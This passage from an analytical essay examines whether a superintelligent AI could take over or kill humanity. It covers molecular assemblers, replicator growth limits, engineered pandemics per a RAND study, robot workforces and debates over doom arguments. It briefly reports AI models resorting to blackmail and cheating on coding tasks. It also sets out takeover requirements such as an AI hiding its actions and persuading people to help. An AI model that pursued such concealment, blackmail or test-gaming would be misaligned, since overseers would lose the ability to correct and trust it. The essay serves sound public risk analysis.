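CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, took up the work with money from the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. Freitas and Merkle are among its researchers. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported that they had repeatedly placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*).

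A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures the tiny current between them. In the company's version, the moving part is a silicon chip with a flat end, and tall molecules standing on the surface below act as the sharp tips. Each molecule is also a tool. It has an adamantane cage with a germanium atom at one corner, three legs that fix it to the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms on top under a protective iodine atom.

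To place one carbon pair, the researchers first prepare the chip's hydrogen-coated silicon surface. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms, leaving two reactive sites on either side of a shallow trough. Another voltage change strips the iodine from the tool at a safe distance from the building site. The researchers then line up the tool with the two sites, set the voltage to zero and bring the surfaces together. On each attempt, they advance 0.05 nanometres further and take an image to check for changes.

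According to their simulations, one carbon atom bonds to the silicon when the surfaces come close enough. As the tool withdraws, its bond to the carbon breaks. The pair briefly stands upright, then tips over and bonds to the other reactive site. The researchers can use a fresh tool to repeat the procedure on top of the carbon pair, which makes a chain of four carbon atoms with both ends on the silicon. Cowie and colleagues built two such chains side by side and recorded how often each step worked.

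| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place another beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair to four | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four yields gives about a 70 percent chance of completing the eight-carbon structure without a failure. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. Single pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. The researchers identified the products from microscope images. These matched simulations closely for the single pair and slightly less well for the four-carbon chain, which nobody had reported before.

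These results refute the broadest version of Smalley's argument, that simple motion in a few directions could not produce precise chemistry. Once the researchers had lined up the tool, they moved it in only one direction, without water or anything like an enzyme, and usually got the product they wanted. They succeeded much as Drexler had said they would, by choosing the conditions carefully. On bare silicon the same tool had left its carbon behind only 54 percent of the time, and the hydrogen coating and two prepared sites raised that to 93 percent. But Smalley's short list has so far grown by only a few entries, all involving small fragments on silicon.

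The companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), deals mainly with removing atoms. On bare silicon, the carbon tool sometimes pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon, and these unpredictable results limited the researchers to about five steps in a row. They shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon to make a stronger bond. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. They used it to dig an L-shaped trench by removing about ten atoms.

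The two papers also offer a rare test of design by calculation. The carbon tool works only if the bond to germanium breaks before the new bond to silicon. Calculations on small stand-in molecules put the difference in strength between the two bonds at only 0.06 electronvolts, or 1.4 kilocalories per mole, which is close to the error of the best practical methods. They also made the new bond slightly weaker, which suggested that the carbon would usually come away with the tool. The experiment showed the opposite. For the redesigned tool, the calculated difference was several times larger, and the researchers correctly predicted the direction in which the redesign would change the outcome. A designer who relies on theory alone would therefore do best to choose reactions with large calculated differences, but that would leave fewer reactions to choose from.

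Jones's warning about surfaces also proved correct. When Blue and colleagues removed one silicon atom, the gap flickered between several shapes, even at 4 kelvin. When they removed two neighbouring atoms from adjacent rows, the surrounding atoms moved and formed a new pair across the trough. The researchers could recognise these changes and sometimes use them, but a designer would have to predict every one of them in an object with millions of atoms.

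All the researchers work or have worked for the company, which has filed patents on the method and keeps the underlying data proprietary. Other laboratories can request data but would need very unusual equipment and custom-made molecules to repeat the experiments.

### From nine steps to a million

A yield of 93 percent is excellent for a new kind of chemistry but far too low for building a machine with millions of atoms. If every step must succeed and each has the same independent chance p, the chance of completing n steps is p<sup>n</sup>.

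| Chance of success per step | 9 steps | 100 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 52% | 0.07% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | practically zero |
| 99.99993% | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 50% |

An X of nine carbon pairs would therefore come out right about half the time without repairs or restarts. For an even chance of completing a million steps without an error, the failure rate could be no higher than about seven in ten million, which is 100,000 times lower than seven in a hundred. Drexler's arm would need more than a million steps, since it has 4 million atoms, not counting its base.

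The perfect scores for removing silicon do not close this gap. A process with a true failure rate of 1 percent would often produce 100 successes in a row, and such a run can't rule out a rate of about 3 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that failures are rarer than seven in ten million, the company would need more than four million successes in a row, which would take about eight years at one a minute, day and night.

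However, neither factories nor living cells depend on flawless steps. The National Research Council explains that as a product gains parts, the chance of an error grows until simple assembly almost never works. Manufacturers get around this by restricting how parts can move and by removing bad parts before the next stage, and both methods could help with molecular assembly.

Suppose a builder makes blocks of nine steps each and tests every block. At 93 percent success per step, about half the blocks are good, so the builder has to make roughly twice as many as the product needs. If the builder tested only after 100 steps, each good block would take about 1,400 attempts. Frequent testing thus makes an otherwise impossible task feasible with extra blocks, as long as the tests are reliable and the blocks can be joined without too many new errors. Such tests would fit naturally at every level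 of Drexler's convergent assembly.

Repair would be better still, because if a failed step left the site unchanged, the builder could try again. At a 93 percent success rate, six failures in a row would happen about once in eight million times, which is already good enough for the million-step object, and the average step would take only 1.08 tries. The critical number would then be how often a failure goes unnoticed or does irreversible damage, rather than how often a step fails.

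The company has made a small start on this. In some attempts to remove one silicon atom, a neighbouring atom also came loose and stayed on the surface. Blue and colleagues picked it up with the same kind of tool and called this a "preliminary form of error correction". Cowie and colleagues can also explain many of their failures. In nine of 351 attempts, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the coating, and other researchers have shown that a microscope can put single hydrogen atoms back. But another 11 attempts left one-off features that Cowie and colleagues could not explain. If such damage cannot be repaired, that rate of about 3 percent is tens of thousands of times too high.

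Correcting errors also takes time. The company's researchers find errors by taking an image after each approach, but Drexler's devices would perform a million operations a second, too fast to image each one. He expected errors to be so rare that the devices would need little checking. If errors are not rare, a factory would need built-in sensors and would run more slowly than he calculated, though it could still be very fast by ordinary standards.

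### What an assembler still needs

No one has built diamond this way. The carbon in the Ottawa experiments forms short chains, while each atom inside a diamond has strong bonds to four others. A builder might avoid Moriarty's problem by starting a diamond-like structure on silicon rather than diamond. That would take additional reactions, including some to add and remove hydrogen as the structure grows. Freitas and Merkle have calculated possible reactions of this kind, but the two papers do not report carrying them out on diamond.

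The structures are also nearly flat. An assembler needs gears, bearings and arms that stand free of the surface, keep their shape and move against each other. The company's longest carbon chain has four atoms, and both ends are fixed to the chip. Once a structure is tall, the tool must reach around parts already there, and the microscope can no longer image everything underneath. Moving parts would also raise Jones's questions about friction, which can't be answered by experiments on fixed chains.

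Temperature is another gap between the experiments and the proposed machines. Ignoring quantum effects, the formula for vibration implies that a tip moves about a ninth as far at 4 kelvin as it does at room temperature, and about half as far at 77 kelvin. The company has removed silicon at 77 kelvin but has reported placing carbon only at 4. Drexler's factory could perhaps run cold with a great deal of refrigeration, but machines that spread through the air and hide in people's blood could not be kept cold.

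The microscope also uses only one tool at a time, and each tool places a single carbon pair before the researchers move on to a fresh one. At one pair a minute, even the 20-million-atom minimal assembler would take 19 years to build. Drexler's one-kilogram factory needs millions of billions of devices that work side by side and reload themselves. More microscopes would help a laboratory, but no industry could make enough of them to approach that number, so Drexler's plan depends on small machines that make other small machines.

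Self-copying is the capability furthest from anything achieved in the laboratory. The Ottawa equipment includes vacuum chambers, cooling systems, electronics and tool molecules that chemists make in flasks, and it can't produce any of these. A self-copying machine must be able to make all its own parts and supply itself with power, instructions and raw materials. Until such a machine exists, better placement of atoms produces precise laboratory samples, and possibly valuable electronic devices, but not exponential growth.

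An AI that controlled a good laboratory could probably speed up this work by testing many tool designs by calculation, recognising products in images and running the microscope continuously. But it could not do the work by emailing DNA sequences to a supplier and having proteins made from them, because the method that has produced results starts with a custom-built microscope in a vacuum.

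## The biological route: replicating organisms and pathogens

Living cells already do much of what assemblers would do in the takeover story. They build molecular machines from coded instructions, run on sunlight or food, and copy themselves without vacuum chambers or refrigeration. Since nobody has built an assembler, defenders of the story now rely on biology. They cite cells as proof that self-copying microscopic factories can exist, and argue that a superior designer could improve on them. They also replace the machines in the story with engineered diseases, as both of the 2025 versions do.

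### Algae as a proof of possibility

Yudkowsky has said in online discussion that he mostly stopped using the word "diamondoid" because readers objected that nobody knows how to assemble diamond. That objection doesn't apply to algae, which make their parts with ribosomes that read genetic instructions and link amino acids into proteins. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the ribosome to a universal 3D printer for the building blocks of life. Ribosomes make only proteins, but some proteins are enzymes, which speed up particular reactions and help to produce other materials, such as bone and the tough polymer in wood. An AI that could write new genetic instructions might therefore get cells to make things that no cell makes now.

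A physicist who has criticised Yudkowsky's claims about nanotechnology replies that a ribosome is not a general assembler, because it only links amino acids. Someone has to design enzymes to produce each new material and put it in the right place. Such enzymes exist in nature for bone and wood, but not for gears or computer chips.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a designer could go far beyond existing cells because evolution is such a poor search process. A mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 percent, which is a large advantage, has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through a whole population. If it does, that takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000. Changes that must happen together are even harder for evolution to produce. If a feature needs five genes and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one individual in 100,000 has all five, whereas an engineer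 can change five parts at once. Freely rotating wheels are useful and simple, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of only three that evolved, all inside molecular machines.

The argument about speed is weaker for microbes than for giraffes or people. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through 768 generations in eleven days, and there are about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria on Earth. Evolution has therefore searched the designs available to single cells far more thoroughly than those available to large animals. It still has trouble producing changes that are useful only in combination, so better cells are probably possible.

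Yudkowsky and Soares also cite cases in which human technology has overtaken nature. Aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds and fly more than ten times as fast. But aircraft can't reproduce, and like almost every machine that outperforms an animal, they need factories, refined fuel and mechanics. Such examples are good evidence that designers can beat evolution at strength or speed, but poor evidence that they can beat it at self-replication in the wild, where engineers have not yet built anything comparable to an alga.

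### Proteins and "static cling"

For more than fifteen years, Yudkowsky has argued that designed machines should outdo cells because they could use stronger bonds. He says proteins are held together by van der Waals forces, which he compares to static cling, while designed machines could use covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. Breaking a covalent bond typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole, while van der Waals attractions usually amount to less than five.

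The physicist objected that this is wrong about proteins. Covalent bonds link the amino acids along the whole chain. The chain then folds, and hydrogen bonds of roughly 10 kilojoules per mole hold neighbouring stretches together. Other forces help fix the final shape, including attraction between charged groups, the tendency of oily parts to avoid water and, in some proteins, covalent links between sulphur atoms. Yudkowsky had started to say "covalently bonded" bacteria instead of "diamondoid" ones, but all living bacteria are covalently bonded.

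An organic chemist who checked the physicist's argument broadly agreed with it, but thought that counting bonds by type is a poor guide to strength, because many weak bonds together can hold better than one strong one. For example, a single long strand pulled from a Kevlar fibre would snap before it slid free. The chemist also partly supported Yudkowsky, since weak interactions give some proteins most of their shape, but these are mainly hydrogen bonds and hydrophobic interactions, not van der Waals forces.

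Yudkowsky answered that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joint, so steel beams taped together are only as strong as the tape. He agreed to retire one version of his statement, which ignored the covalent bonds in wood. He also conceded that his explanation does not work for bone, whose individual bonds are about as strong as those in diamond. Bone is weaker mainly because its structure is irregular and full of faults. The supplement now states that proteins have covalent backbones, but still that van der Waals forces are the main thing holding the folds in place.

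Yudkowsky's wording was wrong, but his main comparison still holds, because diamond is far harder than flesh whatever holds the flesh together. A more important objection is that hardness may not make a better organism. Diamond shatters under a hammer, while wood resists cracks much better. A cell can break down a damaged protein and reuse the amino acids, but recycling a damaged diamond part would mean taking it apart almost atom by atom. Enzymes depend on weak bonds to grip a molecule and then release it. Bacteria and parasites made of ordinary protein also invade human bodies all the time, so the scenario depends less on hard machines than Yudkowsky's emphasis on strength suggests.

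### Why a better cell may still be a cell

Another critic, who writes about chemistry, argues that any self-copying machine of this size would end up needing something like enzymes:

1. To copy itself, the machine must turn whatever it finds into fuel and parts, which takes many different reactions.
2. It must speed up those reactions and not others, so it needs molecules that recognise and grip particular raw materials.
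3. To grip a molecule, drive a reaction and let go, these tools must change shape. Some of their bonds therefore have to be weak, which rules out high temperatures.
4. Tiny parts clump together when dry, so the machine needs a liquid inside it, and water is by far the best choice.
5. Flexible molecules in warm water shake violently, so a rigid arm can't use them to place atoms precisely.

A machine that met these requirements would be a cell. It would need ribosomes to make its enzymes, and its positioning arms would be useful only for building more arms. The critic adds that cells already have many of the supposed advantages of designed machines. They carry large cargo along tracks, keep related reactions in separate compartments and pass molecules directly from one enzyme to the next.

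The third step is too strong as a general rule. The organic chemist points out that some small, entirely covalent catalysts do the same job as enzymes without large changes of shape, although they are usually less active. In the Ottawa experiments, a stiff tool placed carbon on silicon in a vacuum without an enzyme. But chemists had made that tool in flasks, and the laboratory supplied the vacuum, the cold and the electricity. The critic's argument is therefore strong against diamond bacteria that live in the open and feed themselves, but much weaker against a factory that receives power and purified chemicals from outside. A reader of the critic's argument suggested combining cells, which would do the multiplying, with rigid machines, which would make the products that cells can't.

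The critic thinks that biology can be improved, but that most clever ideas about cells turn out to be impossible, useless or already in use somewhere. The critic has proposed a way of capturing carbon dioxide that would be more efficient than the natural ones. If that is right, an AI could improve on algae, though the improved algae would still need water, nutrients and moderate temperatures.

### Thirty hours to a billion tonnes

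A bacterium weighs about a picogram, a millionth of a millionth of a gram. A population that starts with one bacterium has to double about 90 times to reach a billion tonnes, a 10<sup>27</sup>-fold increase in mass. The time this takes depends only on how long each doubling lasts.

| Replicator | Doubling time | Time to a billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria | 20 minutes | 30 hours |
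| Artificial replicator, by Drexler's estimate | 1 hour | 4 days |
| Fastest known alga | about 2 hours | 8 days |
| Ordinary alga | about 15 hours | 8 weeks |

By the same arithmetic, the bacteria would outweigh the Earth 14 hours later. This has not happened in more than three billion years of bacterial life, because the fastest bacteria keep up their record pace only in warm, rich food with the right acidity, and they soon run out of it. A colony's growth also stops being exponential once it can grow only at its edges.

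The last few doublings are unrealistic because they would take too much energy. Drexler estimated that building diamond-like machines would use about 100 million joules per kilogram. At that rate, a population that doubled from half a billion tonnes to a billion in 20 minutes would need about a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated such limits for machines that eat living things. "Ecophagy" is his word for the consumption of the whole biosphere, often called the "grey goo" scenario. He estimated that a minimal replicator of 70 million atoms might copy itself in about 100 seconds. Unimpeded, its descendants could turn all the carbon in living things into machines in a little over two hours.

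Several things would hinder the machines' spread. Rocks contain very little usable energy, so the machines would have to get most of theirs from plants and other organisms. The wind would take about a month to spread them across the globe from one starting point, though less from many. They might also run short of materials. The designs that Freitas examined need a much higher proportion of sulphur than living things or rocks contain, so collecting it could slow replication by a factor of up to 41. Real organisms face similar shortages, such as the lack of iron that limits plankton growth in much of the open ocean.

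Heat is the most restrictive limit in his analysis. Living things weigh about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms in total, and converting all of that at 100 million joules per kilogram would release about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more. If its surface warmed by 4°C, it would radiate roughly 10<sup>16</sup> watts more, and releasing the heat at that rate would take about 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 20 months. Faster machines would make the planet hotter and so be easier to detect, and sufficiently fast ones would burn the biomass they feed on.

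The limit depends heavily on the machines' efficiency. Drexler thought that, in theory, some manufacturing might waste only a thousandth as much energy. Freitas calculated that the last and largest round of copying could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in living things. He knew of no design that could do this, and expected machines that digest every kind of organism to be complicated and wasteful.

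Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the true minimum time needed to consume the biosphere might be anywhere from three hours to thirty days. They argue that Freitas gave his machines more radiation shielding than they needed because he assumed that a single hit would disable them. But machines with less shielding would still produce heat. Freitas's formula, with 100 million joules per kilogram, implies that finishing in thirty days would raise the average surface temperature to about 65°C, and finishing in three hours to more than 800°C. The shortest times in their range therefore require machines that are both light and extremely efficient.

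The supplement also cites Freitas for machines that would both blot out the sun within three days and devour all living things. His paper treats these as separate cases. In the fast case, the machines float in the air and feed on sunlight and carbon dioxide. They could block the sun after about two days, but they would then shade each other, and their numbers would stop growing exponentially. Using up the rest of the carbon in the air would take another 72 days. This case also assumes that the machines consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, an email sent a month after the paper, Finney (2000) doubted that this was possible, since most designs of any size also need heavier elements. The four lighter elements make up 91 percent of one of the three designs whose composition Freitas listed, and less than 40 percent of each of the other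 two.

Growth would also slow because replicators wear out or suffer damage after making some number of copies, as Freitas and Merkle note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The ecophagy analysis leaves out predators, which are a major check on real microbes. Small animals graze on algae, other microbes eat bacteria, and viruses kill both. Nothing alive today eats diamond, so a diamond machine might have no enemies at first. But a replicator that was easier to build because it resembled a living cell would probably have some of a cell's enemies.

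A fast replicator would still be dangerous within these limits. Twenty months is very little time to save the biosphere, and a much smaller population could still kill people. The limits do allow time to notice the replicator. Freitas thought careful monitoring would catch every case he examined early enough for a defence, but his defence consists of equally advanced machines that people have already built. In the takeover story only the AI has such machines, so early detection might not help. He also assumes that defenders are already looking for the replicators. In his airborne case, the machines go from blocking 1 percent of sunlight to blocking all of it in only about three and a half hours.

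### What a pandemic would have to do

A disease multiplies inside the people it infects, so it does not have to convert the biosphere, and it needs no new kind of chemistry. But to end humanity by itself, it would have to reach almost everyone, kill almost everyone it reaches, persist despite every attempt to stop it, and leave no isolated group large enough to recover.

RAND, a US research organisation, published a study of AI and human extinction in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues tried to disprove their starting hypothesis, that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes further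 findings from the study.

| Requirement | What the RAND team concluded |
|---|---|
| Reach | Rapid spread around the world is probably possible |
| Lethality | Close to 100 percent is probably possible, but 99.99 percent would leave more than 800,000 people |
| No effective response | The AI would have to hide its actions and rely on people or very capable robots |
| No isolated survivors | Communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill them |

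The last requirement is the hardest. Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 people out of about eight billion, a pandemic would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. Even a disease that killed everyone exposed to it would leave eight million survivors if one person in a thousand never came into contact with it. The AI would therefore need another way to reach islands, remote villages, ships and shelters after ordinary transport had stopped.

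The RAND team could not rule out the pathogen scenario as a route to extinction, but could not determine whether it was a likely one. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They thought that deliberately releasing greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the planet uninhabitable, though it was unclear what an AI would contribute to this. People who cite the study as proof that AI can't cause extinction misread it.

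According to the team, an AI would need four capabilities, and its plan would fail if it lacked any of them. It must:

- have extinction as an objective;
- control the relevant physical systems;
- persuade people to help while it hides what it is doing;
- keep running without people to maintain it.

The first condition conflicts with the usual form of the takeover argument, in which the AI does not aim to kill anyone and people die because it uses the planet for something else. The condition is reasonable for the three methods that RAND studied, because killing the last survivors would take deliberate effort. But an industry that expanded until it took over all farmland could cause extinction as a side effect, and the study did not examine that case.

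*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a 2025 reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, raises a different objection, that an AI doesn't have to kill everyone to take control. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and a country of nine million surrendered. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted. This is a good reason not to treat survival of the species as the only measure of danger, but it doesn't show that a pandemic would give an AI control. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy and govern the country. A disease can weaken a society, but an AI would still need some other means of governing it.

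The reply also objects that RAND considered only three methods, while a superintelligence might find others. Any such list could be incomplete, which limits how much reassurance the study can offer, but the possibility of an unknown method is not evidence of danger. RAND's more worrying finding about pathogens, which the reply quotes, is that various human groups could plausibly carry out an attack with a new pathogen in the future. If so, the danger does not require an intelligence explosion or an AI with aims of its own.

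### Running the world without people

A successful pandemic would threaten the infrastructure the AI needs to run. Power stations need fuel, spare parts and repair crews. Chip factories need extremely pure chemicals and precise equipment from many other companies, which have suppliers of their own. According to the RAND study, as quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down" if enough people died.

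Yudkowsky accepts this point. When a reader suggested that he talk about pandemics instead of nanotechnology, he replied that a pandemic can't replace nanotechnology in his argument because, until an AI has its own industry, it has no good reason to kill the people who keep its computers running. Algae matter to him because an AI that could redesign them to build computing hardware as well as more algae could do without human industry. Cells do build one kind of computer, the brain. But nobody knows how to run an AI system on living tissue or how to get algae to make chips, so this step requires as much new technology as the assembler did.

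Others in the same discussion argued that ordinary robots might be enough. Most of the world economy feeds, houses, transports and entertains people, and an AI could let that part collapse. It might need only some power stations, some data centres and a slowly growing robot workforce, and it could shut down most of its own chips to save energy. Yudkowsky replied that existing robots under moderately intelligent control could not rebuild a collapsed economy, though he thought a superintelligence might manage it with the same robots.

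Existing chips would give the AI some time. If a tenth of them failed every year, half would still work after six and a half years. Maintaining their power supply would be more urgent, because a breakdown at a power station or on the grid would need repair much sooner. The AI would need enough robots at the start to keep some electricity flowing and then rebuild mines, refineries and factories before too many chips failed. Nobody has worked out how large that first workforce would have to be.

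A cautious AI would therefore build the robots first, as the one in *AI 2027* does. It could instead keep some people alive to do the work, but it would have to control them, and they could sabotage the equipment. Robots would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves, which is the other job RAND identified. The RAND team thought the pathogen scenario would require generally capable robots to be common, and the reply from the Existential Risk Observatory suggests that they may be soon.

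## Does the case for catastrophic AI risk depend on this scenario?

An AI is very unlikely to go from ordering proteins by mail to building molecular assemblers within a week, and a pandemic alone would leave it without a workforce. Many defenders of the wider argument reply that this hardly matters, because the story was only an example of how a superintelligence might win. Critics answer that if every example fails, there is little reason to believe the general claim.

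### The grandmaster argument

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another of the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. Only a player at least as good as Stockfish could predict its moves, but it is easy to predict that it will win. They think the same holds for an AI that acts in the real world. As it gets smarter, its methods become harder to predict and its success becomes easier to predict. On this view, a critic who shows that diamondoid bacteria wouldn't work has ruled out one method, and the AI will choose a better one.

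*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes a harder hypothetical chess match, in which all the world's grandmasters confer over one move a day, and still favors the program AlphaZero to win. But it concludes from chess that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

Skill can't make up for every disadvantage. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal cites an estimated 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish from an equal position, then asks how many pieces the program would have to give up before an amateur could win. With only a king, Stockfish could not win however well it played. An AI that starts with no factories or army, and runs on computers its opponents can unplug, is also handicapped. The grandmaster argument does not show how large that handicap is. Concrete routes to takeover are meant to show that the AI could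 overcome it, so it matters whether those routes would work.

Chess players can also see the whole board, unlike anyone trying to predict world events. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of the experiment, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, compares those events to the weather. Someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would still struggle to forecast the weather a year ahead, so greater intelligence might not decide a single struggle for world domination. But builders can make a house that stays dry in most weather without a forecast, and a clever AI would look for plans that likewise work under most conditions.

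Defenders sometimes appeal to history instead. Humans overpowered chimpanzees by means that no chimpanzee could have listed, and an army from 2000 would easily crush one from 1800. But the army from 2000 brings its tanks and aircraft. An AI that has just become superintelligent is more like a few officers who arrive in 1800 with only their knowledge, and who would need years and a great deal of local help to build tanks or aircraft.

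### "Some other way"

In an old LessWrong discussion, one defender imagined a world in which Drexler had died before he thought of molecular nanotechnology. People in that world might study cyberattacks, notice that humans can carry those out too, and conclude that AI was no special threat. Their list of dangers would be missing an important one, and no list can include methods that nobody has thought of.

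A critic replied that one could dismiss any reassuring evidence this way, since there might always be another method. The defender partly conceded, saying that if nobody could find a single example in which superior intelligence helped, that would be evidence that it did not help much.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such evidence should count. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that a superintelligence would have many ways to win. If they are right, each proposed way has an even chance of surviving inspection; if they are wrong, there are no ways to win and every proposal fails. Their confidence should drop to 67 percent after one proposal fails and to 33 percent after three. A run of failures should therefore change many minds, even though a single failure should change few. Someone who stays at 80 percent throughout is not treating the examples as evidence, so they can't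 fairly cite the ones that seem to succeed.

Not all of the routes examined so far have failed in this sense. The RAND team could not rule out a pathogen, and nobody has shown that a robot workforce is impossible. Close inspection has cast more doubt on whether the routes would be fast and secret than on whether they are possible.

### Unfalsifiable stories

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book more broadly, arguing against its claims that AI systems trained by present methods will have alien aims and that people will get only one chance to correct them. They do not discuss nanotechnology or dispute that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the debate.

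Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about aims with six examples of AI misbehaviour, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks, and a version of the chatbot Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are rare, human failings. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour on the grounds that companies train their models to seem friendly. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, which is logically possible but implausible without specific evidence.

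In arguing that there is only a single chance, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time when AI is too weak to kill everyone from the time when it would succeed if it tried. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which people can see failures and correct them, as companies did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

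In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one commenter argues that an AI need not be alien to be dangerous, because a human with ordinary selfish preferences and superhuman power would be dangerous too. This answers the point about human failings well. Others say that a logical argument about future systems can be sound even if present systems do not show the problem. That is true, but such an argument is no more certain than its premises, which here concern how training shapes an AI's aims.

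*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply on LessWrong, notes that no current model could survive without people. The absence of takeover attempts is therefore weak evidence about what a more capable model would do. The reply also cites *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which the company OpenBrain improves its agents step by step and still fails to notice that Agent-3 has the wrong aims. The scenario can illustrate how gradual correction might fail, but it is not evidence that gradual correction will fail.

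*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* shares Barnett and colleagues' optimism about gradual correction, but points out that an unfalsifiable argument may still be right. Much depends on someone's prior beliefs and on how heavily they weigh theory against experience. The argument's defenders add that they predicted capable, general, agent-like AI when most people did not, and that events could have proved them wrong. However, those predictions do not distinguish their view from that of an optimist who expected the same AI but no disaster. The optimist has a similar problem, because nobody can test in advance whether gradual correction will still work on a superintelligence.

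Although Barnett and colleagues leave nanotechnology out, it affects their dispute about whether people get only one chance. People would have no time to learn from a failed takeover if an AI could go from harmless to unbeatable in a week, but the stage in between would last much longer if the AI had to gather power through companies, factories and armies.

### Adding up the chances

Both sides can produce a calculation that seems to favour them. Suppose, for illustration, that a route to takeover has five steps, each with a 70 percent chance. Multiplying them gives 17 percent, which makes the story look unlikely. But if there are three independent routes with a 17 percent chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83<sup>3</sup>, or 43 percent, which makes takeover look quite likely.

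The 17 percent is correct only if each 70 percent is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. People tend to judge steps one at a time, although the steps are correlated. For instance, an AI clever enough to invent new weapons is probably also good at hiding them. If the five steps always either all happened or all failed, the chance of the whole route would be 70 percent.

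The 43 percent figure is wrong for a different reason. The routes share premises, since each requires AI to become far more capable than people and to have aims that conflict with theirs. Suppose three of the five steps are common to every route and the other two differ. The chance that all three common steps hold is 34 percent. If they do, each route has a 49 percent chance of succeeding, and there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of the three routes succeeds. The overall chance is therefore 30 percent, and adding more routes could not raise it above 34 percent.

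With these figures, removing one route, such as nanotechnology, lowers the total only from 30 to 25 percent. Halving the chance of the common steps lowers it from 30 to 15 percent. The dispute about AI's aims would then matter more than the dispute about assemblers. But this result depends on treating the three routes as equally likely to work. If nanotechnology were the only route with a real chance of working, removing it would bring the total close to zero.

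There may also be several ways to avoid disaster, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*. He thinks these may be more independent of each other than the dangers are, because people who want to solve the problem will exist in any case, whereas hostile AI systems will exist only if people have already failed at part of it. *Varieties of doom* likewise describes the outcomes that people group under "doom" as interlocking and "not mutually independent".

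A calculation of this kind can be no more reliable than the numbers that go into it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of AI doom with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who studied parish death records in 1662. Graunt found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone could check his sums against the same records. There are no records of AI takeovers, so the five 70 percent figures multiplied in this calculation are personal judgments.

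### What the nanotechnology step contributes

Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument does not depend on nanotechnology. One LessWrong commenter partly disagreed, arguing that nanotechnology matters for the version in which AI kills everyone without warning or visible preparation. It also seems to affect how confident some people are. One defender gave it as a main reason for thinking the world "brittle", meaning that a clever enough mind could easily overturn it.

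In the scenario, molecular machines give the AI surprise, a decisive strategic advantage and independence from human industry all at once. The table compares these machines with slower means.

| Means | Surprise | Decisive advantage | Independence from human industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular machines, as in the story | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes | Probably only for a while | No |
| Persuasion | In part | Only while its allies stay loyal | No |
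| Economic power | Hard to hide on a large scale | Only while governments protect its property | No, unless it buys enough robots |
| Robots | Hard to hide on a large scale | Yes, with enough of them under its control | Yes, once they can maintain and replace themselves |

**Surprise.** Hacking comes closest to being as secret as building nanotechnology in a beaker. An AI could break into many networks and wait, and people might get no warning until it struck. Persuasion is partly hidden because each person sees only their own conversations with the AI, but each additional helper might tell others. Large purchases and robot factories leave records and would probably be visible for months or years.

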